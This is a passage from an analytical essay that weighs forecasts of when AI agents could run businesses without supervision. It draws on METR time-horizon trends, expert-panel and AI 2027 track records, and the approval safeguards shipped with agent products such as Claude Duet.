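The best argument for a date around 2050 is that the panel's milestone covers every occupation, so the last occupation to meet it determines the date. In METR's comparison of different fields, the horizon in the slowest field doubled every 17 months. Suppose agents improve at that rate in some profession, their horizon there is 100 times shorter than on METR's tests, and the work includes month-long tasks that need 99% reliability. Agents would start with a horizon of half an hour and need one of 41,750 hours.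 That would take 16.35 doublings, or 278 months, which puts the date at February 2050.

All three of those assumptions lie within the ranges used for the projected dates, and among hundreds of occupations, at least one probably combines a slow pace with a high penalty. A forecaster could therefore fully accept METR's trend for software and still answer 2050.

Long tasks in such a profession are also hard to practise because real business can't be sped up. A developer that ran 1,000 shops for a year would get only 12,000 month-long attempts, and it would be hard to tell which decisions had made a shop succeed. Simulated shops are faster, but how much an agent learns from them depends on how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. Agents' progress in business could therefore lag behind their progress in software for years, even if the software trend continued.

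The panel also seems to have expected the software trend to slow soon. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's measure, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. But the median date for reaching 8 hours was 2030. That further increase is about 1.2 doublings, at roughly two and a half to three years each. The slowdown is an inference from two medians that may come from different people, and forecasters often answer each question separately.

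This part of the panel's case has held up poorly. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's trend passed 8 hours in early November 2026, years ahead of the experts' median and more than a year ahead of the superforecasters' 2028. Software test results since then don't show whether progress transfers to other work, so that doubt remains.

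Even if that doubt is right and agents improve at business work only at METR's slowest rate, the middle case for a shop is 2038, which is earlier than the panel's date. A date of 2050 requires both slow progress and a much harder job than running a shop.

#### Long projects made of shorter ones

Cotra suggests that the formula's dates could instead be too late, because longer projects are easier to divide among workers. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging task, since each step depends on the last. They can split a month-long project fairly well, and a project that takes years should nearly always be split. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

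If "consistently" means 80% of the time, agents need a 50% horizon of 424 hours to complete 80-hour tasks consistently. On the current trend, they will reach that horizon in November 2027. With the business penalty of 15, the date is January 2029, four months before the middle case.

However, all the pieces have to succeed. If the 167-hour month consists of two halves that succeed or fail independently, each half must succeed 89% of the time for the whole month to have an 80% chance of success. On METR's curve, this puts the date about a month later than if the month were one task. Dividing the work helps only if the managing agent catches failures and has the work redone. Cotra doubts that the approach will fully work, since planning a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months. She expects it to work best in software.

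### Track records

Since 2025, agents' test results have mostly improved faster than forecast. METR's original paper projected that agents would reach a horizon of 167 hours on software tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. If the current trend continues, they will reach it in June 2027, about a year and a half before the early end of that range. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, less than half the 50 hours projected by the trend.

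She may have overcorrected. In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software tasks METR used then, which is twice the trend value. METR's newer tasks are more open-ended, so her guess could still be right for the older kind. If both forecasts were off by a factor of two, each missed by one doubling, or less than four months of progress.

The expert panel also expected slower progress in mathematics than has occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. That is about four percentage points a year if spread evenly. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis,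 which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). One early success doesn't prove that the 60% was wrong, but the panel thought such a result unlikely so soon. Murphy and colleagues also found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, so many experts expect much earlier dates than the median.

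*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress that year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would help software research, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

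The group's published graph of time horizons contained an error. The 80% horizon grew at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's model at the time. The graph therefore makes it look as if the group badly overestimated the trend, although its model was about right.

Since then the group has often revised its forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, attributes the return to earlier dates to rapid progress at Anthropic. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and three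 months later the whole group expected one in 2027.

Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but these revisions are large. The move from late 2029 to mid-2028 is about 18 months, equivalent to five doublings at the current pace. Under the August models, the speed-up that the group now infers from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. Either something very unlikely happened or the models were too confident, and the group is investigating what went wrong with them. The 2027 date will probably move again.

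Predictions about commercial results have a mixed record. The one-person billion-dollar company has not appeared by the predicted date, but OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion that *AI 2027* predicted. Revenue can grow quickly while people check everything the agents do, but a business isn't unsupervised until that checking stops. Test scores have risen faster than forecasters expected, which is therefore a reason to take METR's fast trend seriously, but a weaker reason to expect unsupervised businesses early.

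### Incentives and products

OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents and need investors to pay for computing power, so they benefit when people expect capable agents soon. They also choose which internal results to publish. But commercial motives don't fully explain the early dates. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The AI Futures Project has no agents to sell and gives earlier dates than OpenAI does, though it has a different motive for urgency because it wants the industry to pause.

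The tasks that companies let their agents do for customers are in some ways better evidence than the companies' forecasts, because a company that removes safeguards too early will face angry customers and possibly lawsuits. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, an agent that monitors a user's applications, looks for tasks and works on them in the background. It is aimed at professionals, entrepreneurs and small-business owners, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026). It prepares financial forecasts, schedules meetings and builds web applications, which is a fair part of a small company's office work.

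Anthropic shipped Duet with approval rules, so a business that uses it still has a person in charge. The company also acknowledges that Duet can misjudge which tasks deserve attention. Luna showed the same weakness at Andon Market when it let an employee's lateness go on for weeks. This weakness matters most in an unsupervised month, because no owner would be reading Duet's updates every morning to spot problems such as a neglected supplier.

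Competitors allow somewhat more. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through accounts a user connects. Permission to spend money is one requirement for running a business alone, but the account owner can still see each purchase and stop the next one.

Approval rules are weak evidence about dates further ahead, because Anthropic would have good reason to include them in October 2026 whether it expected agents to run a business alone in 2028 or in 2050. They do count against its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Duet went on sale only a few months before that date, as a preview for some American subscribers, and Anthropic warned that it may overlook important things.
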